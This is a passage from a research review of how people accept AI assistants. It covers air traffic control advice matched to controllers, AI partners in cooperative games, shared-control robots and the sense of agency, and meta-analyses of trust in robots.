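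The controllers may have rejected the advice out of prejudice against machines, since they thought a computer had produced it. A follow-up project in 2014 and 2015 tested this explanation and two others: that controllers solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, and that they could not see what the advice was meant to achieve.

The evidence for inconsistency is the strongest. Westin re-examined the solutions that the sixteen controllers had recorded without advice, and counted a controller as consistent if they solved a conflict the same way in at least three of four attempts. In one scenario, 63 solutions took 32 different forms, and only one controller consistently chose the same aircraft, type of instruction and direction. In another scenario, all sixteen consistently sent the same aircraft ahead of the other, but used different instructions to do it.

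A controller might care a lot about which aircraft goes first and very little about whether she uses a turn or a change of speed to arrange it. The replays had been matched on these details. A replay could therefore differ from what she wanted that day, and a colleague's "different" solution could produce the traffic pattern she preferred. Either would make the measured benefit of matching smaller than the true benefit.

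Some of the "own" solutions in MUFASA were also averages of what a controller did across repetitions, while others were exact copies, according to Westin, Borst and Hilburn in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. An average of two sensible solutions may be one that the controller would never choose.

For the same follow-up, fourteen Swedish controllers and trainees each solved a right-angle conflict four times. Ten were consistent by at least one of four definitions, but only three met the strictest, which required turning the same aircraft to the right each time. Seven consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B, but when the researchers later asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody gave that answer, and four described the opposite. A designer who wants to match users would have to decide whether to copy what they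 do or what they say they want.

To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation, though the solutions were the same under both labels. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, and the one they rejected was a controller's own solution labeled as automation. Because they accepted almost everything, acceptance rates could not show an effect of either likeness or the supposed source. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance was a poor measure of approval here.

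In a questionnaire afterwards, the controllers slightly favoured the supposed human source. On average, they favoured it most when asked whose solutions were more like their own, although the solutions did not differ. Two of the five controllers were neutral on every question, so this reflects the views of three people. Still, it suggests that how similar an adviser seems to people depends partly on what they believe about it, and a designer could make an assistant seem similar to its users without matching its solutions to theirs.

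The third study tested whether controllers would accept unfamiliar advice more readily if they could see the reasons for it. Nine trainees used two versions of the display. The simpler one showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the fuller one showed which were safe at every speed the aircraft could fly. The researchers expected the fuller display to make matching less important.

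The trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own solutions (77.8%) and 12 of 18 based on someone else's (66.7%). Westin and colleagues call this a replication of the MUFASA result, but the difference was only two acceptances and far from statistically significant. Acceptance was 72.2% with each display. The follow-up also used a symmetrical conflict, chosen so that no solution was obviously best. A smaller effect would be expected if part of the MUFASA difference came from some solutions being better than others, but nine trainees are too few to show this.

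With the fuller display, trainees agreed most with the solutions that were not their own. Westin plausibly suggests that this is because they had recorded their solutions on the simpler display, which made it hard to see how a change of speed would help. When the fuller display made this easy, they used speed more, and their old solutions may have stopped looking good to them. A record of someone's preferences can therefore go out of date when the tools change, even if the person hasn't changed.

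### Personal, group and optimal advice

MUFASA compared a person's own solution with a colleague's, so it could not show whether people would give up a familiar solution for an optimised one. MAHALO, a later European project, made that comparison. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice, in six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they returned to work with an AI agent that gave three kinds of advice:

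- *Personal advice* followed the patterns in that controller's own solutions.
- *Group advice* came from a neural network trained on the solutions of all the controllers, 720 in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden, where the researchers added the Italian data.
- *Optimal advice* came from a reinforcement-learning system that used no human solutions and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

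The researchers had planned to train a separate network on each controller, but they had too little data for the networks to learn reliably. Instead, they based the personal advice on patterns they found in each controller's six solutions to a scenario. MAHALO therefore tested what effect personal advice might have if a machine could learn to give it.

The agent showed its advice in one of three ways: as a line for the suggested heading, as the line plus a diagram of safe and unsafe options, or as both with a written explanation that included the intended distance between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two scenarios. They could accept a suggestion, adjust the heading slightly, or change it more drastically. Only the Swedish controllers could reject a suggestion and move the other aircraft instead.

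The table shows the intended distance between aircraft under the optimal advice, which kind of advice controllers agreed with most, and how much they changed the intended distance on average. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Simulation and angle of conflict | Distance sought by optimal advice | Agreement ratings | Average change to personal / group / optimal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 | optimal higher than personal and group | 1.62 / 1.52 / 0.54 |
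| Italy, 134° | 7.7 | no overall difference | no significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 | personal and optimal higher than group | 0.70 / 1.45 / 2.02 |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 | personal and group higher than optimal | optimal changed most |

Controllers did not consistently prefer the personal advice. In the first Italian scenario, they preferred the optimal advice and usually accepted it unchanged, while they tended to adjust the personal advice. In the second Swedish scenario, the optimal advice came last. But the "optimal" system differed between the two countries because the researchers had given it different options to choose from. In Italy it intervened after about 20 seconds, with small turns that left the aircraft fairly close together. In Sweden it intervened after 96 to 114 seconds and kept them much further apart.

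The Italian controllers also rated the optimal advice as closer to their own preferred solution than the personal advice. On one reading, they did prefer advice that matched what they wanted, but the personal advice failed to capture this and the optimal advice happened to come closer. Most controllers had varied their solutions so much that six examples were a weak basis for inferring a personal style. But if researchers infer what someone prefers from the advice she likes, any advice she likes will count as matching, and no result could count against the theory. To test it, they need to measure preferences before giving the advice.

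Westin and colleagues measured the distance that each controller usually left between aircraft when working without advice. They divided the controllers in each simulation into a half whose usual distance was closer to that of the optimal advice and a half whose distance was further from it. The closer half generally responded better to the advice. In the second Italian scenario, with the written explanation, this half typically kept the intended distance, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

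This is the best evidence in MAHALO that matching matters, but it comes from a search through many comparisons. Seven measures, three kinds of display and four scenarios allow 84 tests, and about four of those would look significant by chance. Eleven differences were significant, and ten of them favoured the closer half. The pattern is fairly convincing, though the tests overlap and the halves contained only seven or nine people.

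Extra explanation did not make the advice more acceptable overall, and the data showed a slight trend toward lower acceptance. The written explanation told controllers what distance the system was aiming for, which made it easier to notice that they would have chosen a different one. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people decide whether advice is suitable, which will sometimes lead them to reject it.

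MAHALO recorded how controllers changed the distance between aircraft, but it does not report how much extra flying each kind of advice caused. A larger distance adds a margin of safety but usually requires a longer detour, so it isn't always better. Without a measure of efficiency, the results can't show whether controllers who preferred personal advice gave anything up by following it.

### What the researchers now recommend

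In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, the MAHALO team (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) advises designers to look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where this is safe and sensible, and explain any advice that goes against those preferences. The team no longer argues for simple imitation. It suggests personalising the distance between aircraft. A controller could set the margin she likes, and the system could find the most efficient route that respects it. The system would then not have to learn her whole style from a handful of examples.

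They also conclude that advice based on a group's preferences brings no added acceptance or agreement, but their data are less clear. Group advice did poorly in the first Swedish scenario, but in the second, controllers agreed with it much more than with the optimal advice. An average can be close to what most people want when they largely agree, but far from everyone's preference when they are split. For example, if half of the controllers would turn an aircraft left and half would turn it right, the average is to fly straight into the conflict.

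More troubling, personal advice worked best with little explanation. Cocchioni and colleagues take this to mean that people don't need explanations as long as the system is doing the right thing. But a controller can't know the system is right just because it agrees with her, and when both are wrong, their agreement gives her little reason to check. Westin warned in 2017 that matching can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well a system performs, which he considered an ethical problem for designers.

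Westin, Borst and Hilburn had earlier proposed a way to get the benefits of both approaches. The assistant would begin by matching its user and, as she came to trust it, gradually introduce better solutions of its own, so that it eventually trained her. These experiments didn't test the idea, because controllers spent too little time with the assistants to develop much trust, and nobody measured what happened when a familiar assistant began to suggest solutions that differed from the user's. Users might keep trusting it, or they might feel that it had become unreliable. The idea may also be harder to apply where help is continuous, as in steering guidance fitted to an individual driver, because the user has no single suggestion to inspect and approve.

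More recent work adapts the timing of help to the controller, whether or not the solutions resemble her own. *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) presents CODA, a European project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026. Its system is meant to anticipate problems with a controller's mental state, such as a peak in workload, and switch on AI tools before those problems cause trouble. In MUFASA, controllers accepted more advice when they were busy, possibly because they checked it less, so an assistant that steps in at those moments will meet little resistance even when its advice is poor.

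## The view that people want control and a share in the work

Perhaps people accept human-like assistants because these leave them in charge and give them something to do, and don't care about likeness itself. For example, when an assistant suggests the solution an air traffic controller would have chosen herself, it doesn't overrule her, so she is still effectively the one deciding.

Most experiments can't separate these explanations, because a partner that acts like the user usually also respects the user's plans. A better test would use a partner that plays nothing like a person but doesn't interfere with the user's plans. The game in *Human-AI Collaboration* included such a partner.

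### Five partners in a target game

Lukas Mayer, Sheer Karny and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the results of the 287 who gave complete answers. In each three-minute round, a player and an AI agent moved around a circular area, catching targets that crossed it in straight lines. Targets were worth up to 15 points, and low-value ones were more common. The player clicked on a target and the game steered her towards it, so she needed to plan well but didn't need steering skill. Only one partner could catch each target, and markers showed which target each was chasing. The partners were meant to get a high team score, but the screen also showed their individual scores.

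All five agents used the same planner. It compared every possible sequence of up to three catches and picked the most valuable. It changed its plan only if a new one was at least 20% better, because people in pilot tests had found agents that changed plans more readily erratic. The researchers then gave each agent a different rule. The table shows how often people chose each agent over the other one they had played with.

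| Agent | Rule | Chosen, at most 5 targets | Chosen, at most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans without knowing which target the player is chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves the player's target alone, along with any others on her path | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but catches targets only in the half of the area where the player isn't | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before each new target for about as long as the player has recently been pausing | 50% | 54% |
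| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but prefers the targets worth least | 67% | 44% |

Each participant played with two of the agents, once with few targets and once with many. The agents had new names and colours the second time, so that people would judge them afresh. After each pair of rounds, participants rated both agents on eight statements and chose the one they preferred to play with.

Even with few targets, when Ignorant's teams had the highest combined score, people rejected it four times out of five.

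They gave up very little by doing so. With few targets, teams with Omit scored almost as much as teams with Ignorant. With many, they scored slightly more, though not reliably so. Omit was as fast as Ignorant and planned in the same way, with one added rule that kept it away from the player's targets. That rule made it far more popular, and people chose it over Ignorant 82% of the time with few targets and 71% with many. This weakens the game's evidence that people prefer a less helpful partner, since one of the most popular partners was about as helpful as the least popular.

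People accepted a strange strategy when it left them more to do, but not when it was merely wasteful. Of all the partners, Bottom-Feeder behaves least like a person, since few people would go after the worst targets on purpose. With few targets, it was the most popular agent. It left the valuable targets to the player and picked up points she would probably have missed. With many targets, there was no reason to chase the worst ones, and people rated it less competent than any other agent and chose it less than half the time.

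### What predicted people's choices

To find out what people were responding to, Mayer and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of analysing choices between two options. It gives each agent a utility, U, and assumes that

log (probability of choosing X / probability of choosing Y) = U(X) − U(Y).

If the utilities are equal, people choose each agent half the time. If X's utility is higher by 1, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1, so people choose it 73% of the time. The researchers calculated utility as a weighted sum of measures from the round, including both scores and the *score inequality*, the difference between them regardless of who was ahead. They also counted *steals*, in which the agent caught a target the player was already chasing.

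The table shows the estimated weights. The Bayes factors in brackets compare how well models with and without each feature fit the data. A value above 3 is moderate evidence that the feature matters, and one above 10 is strong evidence. A value below 1/3 is evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

| Feature | Weight, at most 5 targets | Weight, at most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Player's score | 0.26 (1.2) | 0.13 (1.3) |
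| Agent's score | 0.33 (1.4) | 0.06 (0.8) |
| Score inequality | −0.30 (7.1) | −0.47 (272) |
| Steals by the agent | −0.75 (over 8,000) | −0.20 (2.5) |

People tended to choose the agent whose score was closer to their own, and falling behind the agent seemed to bother them more than getting ahead of it. They also avoided agents that stole targets from them, at least when targets were scarce. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to make a meaningful contribution, and that neither their own score nor the agent's drives their preferences.

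For the part about scores, the data hardly favour either answer, since the Bayes factors for both scores are close to 1. The features are also hard to separate in the model, because score inequality equals the agent's score minus the player's whenever the agent is ahead. A player who wanted more points for herself and fewer for the agent would then look much like one who wanted equality.

The questionnaire also supports the idea of contribution less than one might expect. Agreement with the statement "I contributed more to the team's performance" did not reliably predict which agent people chose. This doesn't refute the conclusion, since someone can want a fair share without wanting the larger one. But the model based on scores, steals and crossing paths predicted only 62% of choices correctly, when guessing would get 50%. A model based on the questionnaire ratings predicted over 80%. The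 ratings had an advantage, though, because people gave them just before choosing and may have rated their favourite higher on everything.

Participants also received a flat $5, so they lost no money by turning down a more productive partner. Paying them by team score would have shown how much money they would give up for a considerate partner.

### Whether likeness still matters

The Delay agent is the closest test of human-like timing. Its pauses followed the player's own recent pauses, so that it would not win simply by being faster. When there were few targets, people scored more with Delay than with any other agent. But they chose it only about half the time, though it should have been a favourite if they wanted a partner that works at a human pace and leaves them a larger share of the work.

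The comparison with Omit is more revealing because the two agents differ only in Delay's pauses. People chose Omit over Delay 77% of the time with few targets and 65% with many. These figures are rough, since only about 29 people would have compared each pair if the researchers spread them evenly. Still, the figures give no sign that slowing an agent to human speed makes people like it more. People may simply have seen a partner standing idle when it could have been scoring points.

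But participants tended to choose the agent they had rated higher on "The bot and I had a similar playing style", whether targets were scarce or plentiful. The only other statement that predicted choices in both conditions was that the bot understood the player's intentions.

This could mean that people want a partner like themselves after all, but their similarity ratings may partly reflect how considerate the partner was. They rated Ignorant's style as less similar to their own than Omit's, even though the two agents plan identically and move at the same speed. The only difference is that Omit stays away from the player's targets. People may feel that a partner plays more like them when it stays out of their way. None of the five agents learned from human play, so the experiment can't show whether people would have liked a truly human-like partner even more.

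An earlier experiment offers another explanation. In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues compared AI partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on one another's hints. According to Mayer and colleagues, people found partners that followed fixed rules more predictable and easier to play with, so they preferred them to partners that had learned to play. Hints that follow no familiar rule are a serious problem in Hanabi because a player who misreads one may play the wrong card.

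Later researchers used Hanabi to look for measures of good teamwork other than the score, and Mayer and colleagues based part of their questionnaire on this work. In Mayer and colleagues' game, people said they understood Ignorant's intentions about as well as those of the other agents, but they still disliked it. Unpredictability probably isn't the reason, since people can dislike a partner taking their target even when they know it is about to happen.

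### The feeling of being in control

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions the *sense of agency*. According to the comparator model, a leading theory, people predict the result of an action and compare it with what happens. A driver who turns the wheel and sees the car turn as she expected feels that she turned it. The feeling weakens if an automatic system makes the car turn less than she expected, even if the car ends up in a better position.

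Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 24 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object. The arm's direction was a mixture of two commands:

movement = α × (robot's command) + (1 − α) × (person's command)

The person steers alone when α = 0, and the robot chooses the direction when α = 1, although even then the arm moves only while the person is using the joystick. Suppose she pushes straight ahead and the robot's command, at the same strength, points 90° to the left. The arm moves 45° to the left of her push when α = 0.5, and about 72° to the left when α = 0.75. Collier and colleagues call the angle between her push and the arm's movement the *disagreement angle*. If both commands point the same way, it is zero for any α.

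An assistant could therefore control the direction completely without weakening its user's sense of agency, as long as it did what she was about to do. On this theory, moving like a human is one way to keep people feeling in control, though not necessarily the only one. It should matter most when the machine can change the result of a person's movement.

As α increased, participants agreed less that the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will", and less with similar statements. They also tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer route to the object (a correlation of 0.52). That correlation was calculated as if the 120 trials came from 120 different people rather than 24, so it is less precise than it looks. But in some trials with a high α, the arm took a nearly direct path and participants still gave ratings above the neutral point.

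Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* that assistance can strengthen the feeling of control. Their 66 participants steered a simulated robot past obstacles, with and without an assistant that changed a command only as much as needed to prevent a collision. With the assistant, nobody hit anything and people finished faster. Participants also agreed more strongly that the robot "accurately followed my actions", although it followed them less exactly than when they steered alone.

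Collier and colleagues assume that people expect the machine to carry out the movement they commanded. Chaubey and colleagues' participants, however, seem to have judged the robot by whether it went where they wanted. A disoriented pilot may push the stick the wrong way when trying to level the wings. If an automatic system reverses her push, it overrides her movement but achieves her aim, and she could experience that as help or as interference. Chaubey and colleagues compared their assistant only with no assistance, so their study doesn't show whether people prefer small corrections to large ones.

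The control view doesn't easily explain the trust ratings in the balancing experiment. The arrows in the second session never changed what the joystick did, so participants who ignored an arrow got exactly the result of their own push. The comparator model gives no obvious reason why arrows from a performance-trained assistant should weaken participants' sense of agency more than arrows from a human-trained one. Participants might still have felt bossed about when arrows contradicted their pushes for much of a trial, but the ratings can't show whether they did.

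### How much control people ask for

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) studied ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a robotic arm to pick up everyday objects. Some steered the gripper themselves, while others clicked on an object on a screen and let the arm fetch it. By the end of three weeks, both methods took about the same time and clicking took much less effort, but the people who clicked weren't correspondingly more satisfied. Collier and colleagues add that average satisfaction was higher with manual control.

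*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, the conference report of the study by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, explains that the researchers assigned each person to one method at random. The participants therefore did not choose control over convenience, although people sometimes cite the study as a case of users doing so. The satisfaction questionnaire covered competence, adaptability and self-esteem. The people who steered manually became much faster over the three weeks, which could have made them feel more competent whether or not they valued control for its own sake.

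The later study *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how a robot arm shared control with them. According to Collier and colleagues, the participants chose settings that did not perform best, even after trying the one that did.

Collier and colleagues also gave their own participants a dial for α that they could turn at any time. Participants turned it down to zero, as people who wanted as much control as possible would, in only 4.7% of trials. In about 20%, they let the robot do almost all the steering. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in more than half of the trials, but the dial started there, and in two-thirds of trials people didn't change the setting once they had begun. They may have been content with an even split, or too busy with the joystick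 to adjust the dial.

Setting the level of help is extra work. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, had 12 people move a cursor to targets with several kinds of assistance. These included a control for setting the amount of help by hand and the researchers' own system, BRACE, which predicts the user's target and helps more as the prediction becomes more certain. Participants reached 86.8% of targets, in 4.5 seconds on average, when they set the level themselves, and 98.3%, in 3.3 seconds, with BRACE. They also rated BRACE best overall, although a few preferred no help.

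BRACE gave little help at first, when its estimate of the target was least certain, so people could still set the direction. It also displayed the estimated target and the amount of help it was giving. Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of people's satisfaction to these displays, so the ratings don't reflect automatic help alone. But the study suggests that people can be satisfied with the help even without an extra control to operate.

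*Control Without Control* (2026) describes assistive robots that adapt to a person's natural behaviour instead of waiting for commands. Nobody told users of one robot that it was adapting to them, but they noticed and felt that they were influencing it. One liked it because it was faster, and another because it "moved slower, like I wanted". A feeding robot sometimes offered a bite too early, and some users felt they had to sit unnaturally still, which weakened their sense of control. Some participants felt in control only when they could give a deliberate signal.

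People also want more control when more is at stake. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. For watering plants and fetching the mail, most preferred a robot that works by itself. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot directly and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

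One of the four robots learned household tasks from its user's demonstrations and then did them alone. In the researchers' model, the sense of agency on a five-point scale is 3.4 for a robot the user steers, 2.5 for one she has taught and 1.5 for one that follows its manufacturer's program. People may therefore accept a robot that copies them because they taught it, and not only because it moves as they do. The human-trained assistants in the balancing experiment learned from other people's recordings, so participants had no such reason to feel that the advice was theirs. However, people rating the taught robot were also told that its user could take over at any time, which may have raised its rating. The robots were also imaginary, so Yang and colleagues can't say whether people would still want to steer one after a few weeks.

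The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) states that sharing control consistently saves time, reduces errors, preserves the sense of agency and makes users more satisfied than either manual or fully automatic control. Other results are less consistent. Collier and colleagues found that more help usually meant less sense of agency, while Chaubey and colleagues found the opposite with an assistant that interfered as little as possible. How the machine shares control and whether people can see what it is trying to do probably matter as much as how much control it has.

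### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Most of these studies didn't measure how much people would give up for control. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) came closer, using a bargaining game in which 243 people earned a bonus for trading well. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two would decide privately whether to accept.

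Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. The Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. The Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. In all three games, players decided each turn whether to use the AI or act alone.

When asked which they would use again, 44% of people chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none of them. But groups with access to the Delegate earned the most. In an earlier study, groups without AI captured 53.7% of the possible gains from trade. Access to the Delegate raised that share by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, the Coach by 2.6 and the Advisor by 0.6.

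On these figures, most people did not choose the help that earned their group the most. But the Delegate's advantage is uncertain. Its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 when Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. Their baseline also came from an earlier experiment rather than from groups randomly assigned to play without AI. The estimated gain in a player's own earnings was smaller and even less certain.

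People also may not have known that keeping control would earn them less, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell them how well the AI could bargain. Many who chose the Advisor said that it was effective, and one liked having its help while keeping "full control". Some may have chosen it because they mistakenly believed that checking the AI's suggestions would earn them more, not because they were willing to give up money for control.

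Players' behaviour during the games was also less lopsided than their stated preferences. They used the Advisor for 55% of their offers and the Delegate for 49%. They were almost as willing to hand over a turn as to ask for a suggestion, perhaps because they could take back control on the next turn.

Zhu and colleagues explain the Delegate's advantage by what they call a human filter, meaning that players with the Advisor or the Coach didn't always pass the AI's better ideas on to the other players. Players with the Advisor changed 29% of the offers it drafted for them, more often making them smaller than larger. About 70% of players with the Coach kept their original offer after hearing its comments.

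But the trades don't fit this explanation well. Accepted offers that players made with the Advisor's help created an average joint gain of 3.20, almost the same as the 3.29 from the Delegate's offers. The larger difference was in the offers people made without any AI, which averaged 3.11 in Delegate games and 2.68 in Advisor games. Good offers from the Delegate may have encouraged everyone to trade more boldly. Or, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the better bargainers may have been the ones who chose to play for themselves when the alternative was handing over the whole turn. The AI also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left people with the Advisor or the Coach less time to think, while the Delegate could simply act.

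Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the AI acts unless the user vetoes the move within a short review period. They haven't tested it, and it would work only where the action can be delayed. In the balancing task, the pendulum can crash in less than a second, so a participant would have to decide in advance how much control to give up.

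## The view that competence earns trust

If people come to trust any assistant that works well, designers don't have to choose between one that helps and one that people like. A defender of this view can accept that strong assistants sometimes get poor ratings, but would reply that those assistants were strong only when working alone. A program that has never practised with people hasn't learned to allow for their slow reactions and mistakes, so it coordinates badly with them and they rate it poorly.

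The original SAC and DDPG assistants from the balancing experiment fit this description. They had practised alone, and Mannan and colleagues used their simulated pilots only to test finished assistants. If the competence view is right, practice with these pilots would have made SAC and DDPG more helpful and more trusted. Their advice might also have become more human-like, but only as a side effect.

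### What makes people trust robots

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes how soldiers treated two military robots. A bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for its excellent work. SWORD, a robot system sent to Iraq in 2007, was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they didn't trust it to act safely.

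Hancock and colleagues then did a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. They separated a robot's *performance*, such as its reliability and failure rate, from its *attributes*, such as its personality, its distance from the person and how human it seemed. The table shows how strongly each was related to trust, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the paper reports them.

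| Robot factor | Correlation with trust | Studies (people) | Effect on trust in experiments, d | Studies (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5 (607) | 0.71 | 2 (554) |
| Attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5 (686) | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 8 (1,119) |

The measure d is the difference between two groups' average trust, in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.71 means the average person with the better-performing robot trusted it more than about 76% of the people with the worse robot trusted theirs. For attributes, the figure is about 68%.

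Performance scores higher on both measures. But its lead in the experiments is modest and based on only two studies. The results of the correlational studies of performance also varied widely, and sampling error accounted for only about 3% of that variation, so the average of 0.34 may hide large differences between robots or tasks.

These studies also mostly compared robots that worked with robots that kept failing, and any theory would predict that people lose trust in the failing ones. The balancing experiment raises the harder question of whether people place more trust in the better of two assistants that both work. The studies also don't show trust developing, because researchers usually measured it once, after a single interaction. They relied almost entirely on questionnaires, and Hancock and colleagues warn that what people report doesn't always match what they do.

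Later meta-analyses give human-like qualities more weight. *Evolving Trust in Robots* updates the 2011 work and finds several more influences on trust. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the update confirmed that factors relating to the robot matter more than those relating to its user. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 65 articles, reports that reliability and anthropomorphism (human-like qualities) both predict trust, and that some predictors are unrelated to how well the AI performs. *Talking body* summarises two further meta-analyses, one covering 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants and the other 108 samples with about 11,000. Both found that human-like qualities increase trust, and the first found a medium-sized effect. *From Tools to Agents*, with data on more than 119,000 people, lists both capability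 and anthropomorphism among the factors that lead people to accept AI.

These results rule out the simplest version of the competence view, in which only performance matters. They don't show that anyone has to give up performance to gain trust, since a robot can be both reliable and human-like. They also provide little evidence about movement, because much of this research concerns faces, voices and styles of conversation. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews experiments that manipulated such qualities and finds mixed results, with several showing no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions. In one of the studies it covers, warmth raised trust more than competence did when a chatbot seemed human, while competence mattered more when the chatbot seemed like a machine. On that evidence, competence should count for a lot in the balancing task, where the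 assistant is an arrow on a screen and so about as machine-like as an assistant can be.

*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* reports an experiment that varied a robot's competence. People watched videos of the robot playing a shell game, in which a player has to follow a hidden object. They trusted the robot more when it played well, partly because they judged it to be more competent. Making the robot more or less human-like did not change how much its competence affected their trust, but the robot looked the same in every video, so the difference in human-likeness may have been too slight to have an effect.

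### Why a strong player can be a poor partner

Many game-playing agents learn by *self-play*, practising with copies of themselves. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain that self-play has produced agents that beat the best humans in competitive games, where they can exploit an opponent's mistakes. It works less well in cooperative games because the agents develop rigid habits that suit only each other.

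Researchers often study this problem with a version of Overcooked, a video game about preparing and serving meals in a cramped kitchen. Suppose an agent is used to playing with a copy of itself, which always passes it plates across the left-hand counter. When a human partner puts the plates on the right, the agent keeps waiting on the left. She may think it is stupid or stubborn, even though it scores very high with its copy.

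One remedy is to train a model to imitate human play and let the agent practise with it. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. As Li and colleagues describe it, the agent practises with other agents saved at several stages of their training, so it has to learn to work with both clumsy and skilled partners. If such an agent can earn people's trust, a designer may not need recordings of human movement.

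Li and colleagues went further with TALENTS, a partner designed to identify what kind of teammate it has. They first trained 24 agents with different habits by rewarding or penalising particular chores, such as washing plates or chopping ingredients. They then trained a network to summarise each agent's recent play in eight numbers that help predict its next actions, and grouped these summaries into types. Finally, they trained TALENTS with artificial teammates of every type, giving it the teammate's type each time.

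With a human teammate, TALENTS has to infer the type. It starts by giving every type the same weight and updates the weights after each action:

new weight ∝ old weight × p^η

Here p is the probability that a teammate of that type would have done what the person just did, and η sets how quickly the weights change. TALENTS plays the response it has learned for the type with the greatest weight. After each update, it shares 40% of the total weight equally among all the types. This keeps any type's weight from getting close to zero, so TALENTS can quickly switch responses when the person changes strategy.

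TALENTS adapts by complementing its teammate's actions rather than copying them. If she is chopping, the best response may be to wash the plates. Westin and colleagues tested a different kind of adaptation, in which air traffic controllers received advice that copied their own solutions.

### Two studies in which score and ratings mostly agree

Li and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play with TALENTS and two other agents, GAMMA and BR. Like TALENTS, GAMMA had practised with artificially generated teammates, but without sorting them into types. BR had practised with the original population of agents instead. Each participant played a four-minute game with each agent, in random order, and was paid $7 plus up to $3 for playing well. The researchers slowed the agents to roughly human speed.

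Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two agents (p = 0.003 for the overall difference). As the competence view predicts, participants also rated TALENTS higher than BR for trust (overall p = 0.04). They gave it higher ratings than BR for fluency too, which is how smoothly the team worked together (overall p = 0.02).

The agreement isn't complete, though, because TALENTS also outscored GAMMA, but Li and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over it in trust or fluency. The evidence on ratings is also weaker than a sample of 119 would provide, because the researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in their tests imply that they analysed scores from about 86 people and ratings from about 64. They used five questionnaires, and neither p-value would remain significant after a strict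 correction for five tests.

The wording of the trust questionnaire may also explain part of the agreement. It asked whether participants felt confident in their teammate's abilities and whether its actions were reliable and predictable. A high-scoring partner would get a higher "trust" rating from people who only meant that it had played well.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained a partner called IBTS for the same kind of game. They were concerned that an agent rarely gets credit for a move that only pays off when a teammate completes it, such as leaving an onion within a teammate's reach. During the first stage of training, an agent therefore earns an extra reward for raising the chance that a teammate will do something useful:

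extra reward = average over teammates of max(q − ω, 0)

Here ω is the predicted chance of a useful follow-up within four steps, given only the current situation, and q is that chance once the agent's action is also known. If leaving the onion there raises the chance from 20% to 50%, the agent earns 0.3 for that teammate. In a later stage, the partner learns to steer the team towards patterns of play that scored highly in training.

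Thirty people tested IBTS against GAMMA and MEP, an agent trained with a deliberately varied population. Ten participants each played with one AI partner at a time, and the other twenty formed ten pairs, each with an AI as the third teammate. Everyone played in three kitchens with each AI. The game advanced only after every player had acted, so the AI couldn't win just by being faster. Participants weren't allowed to talk.

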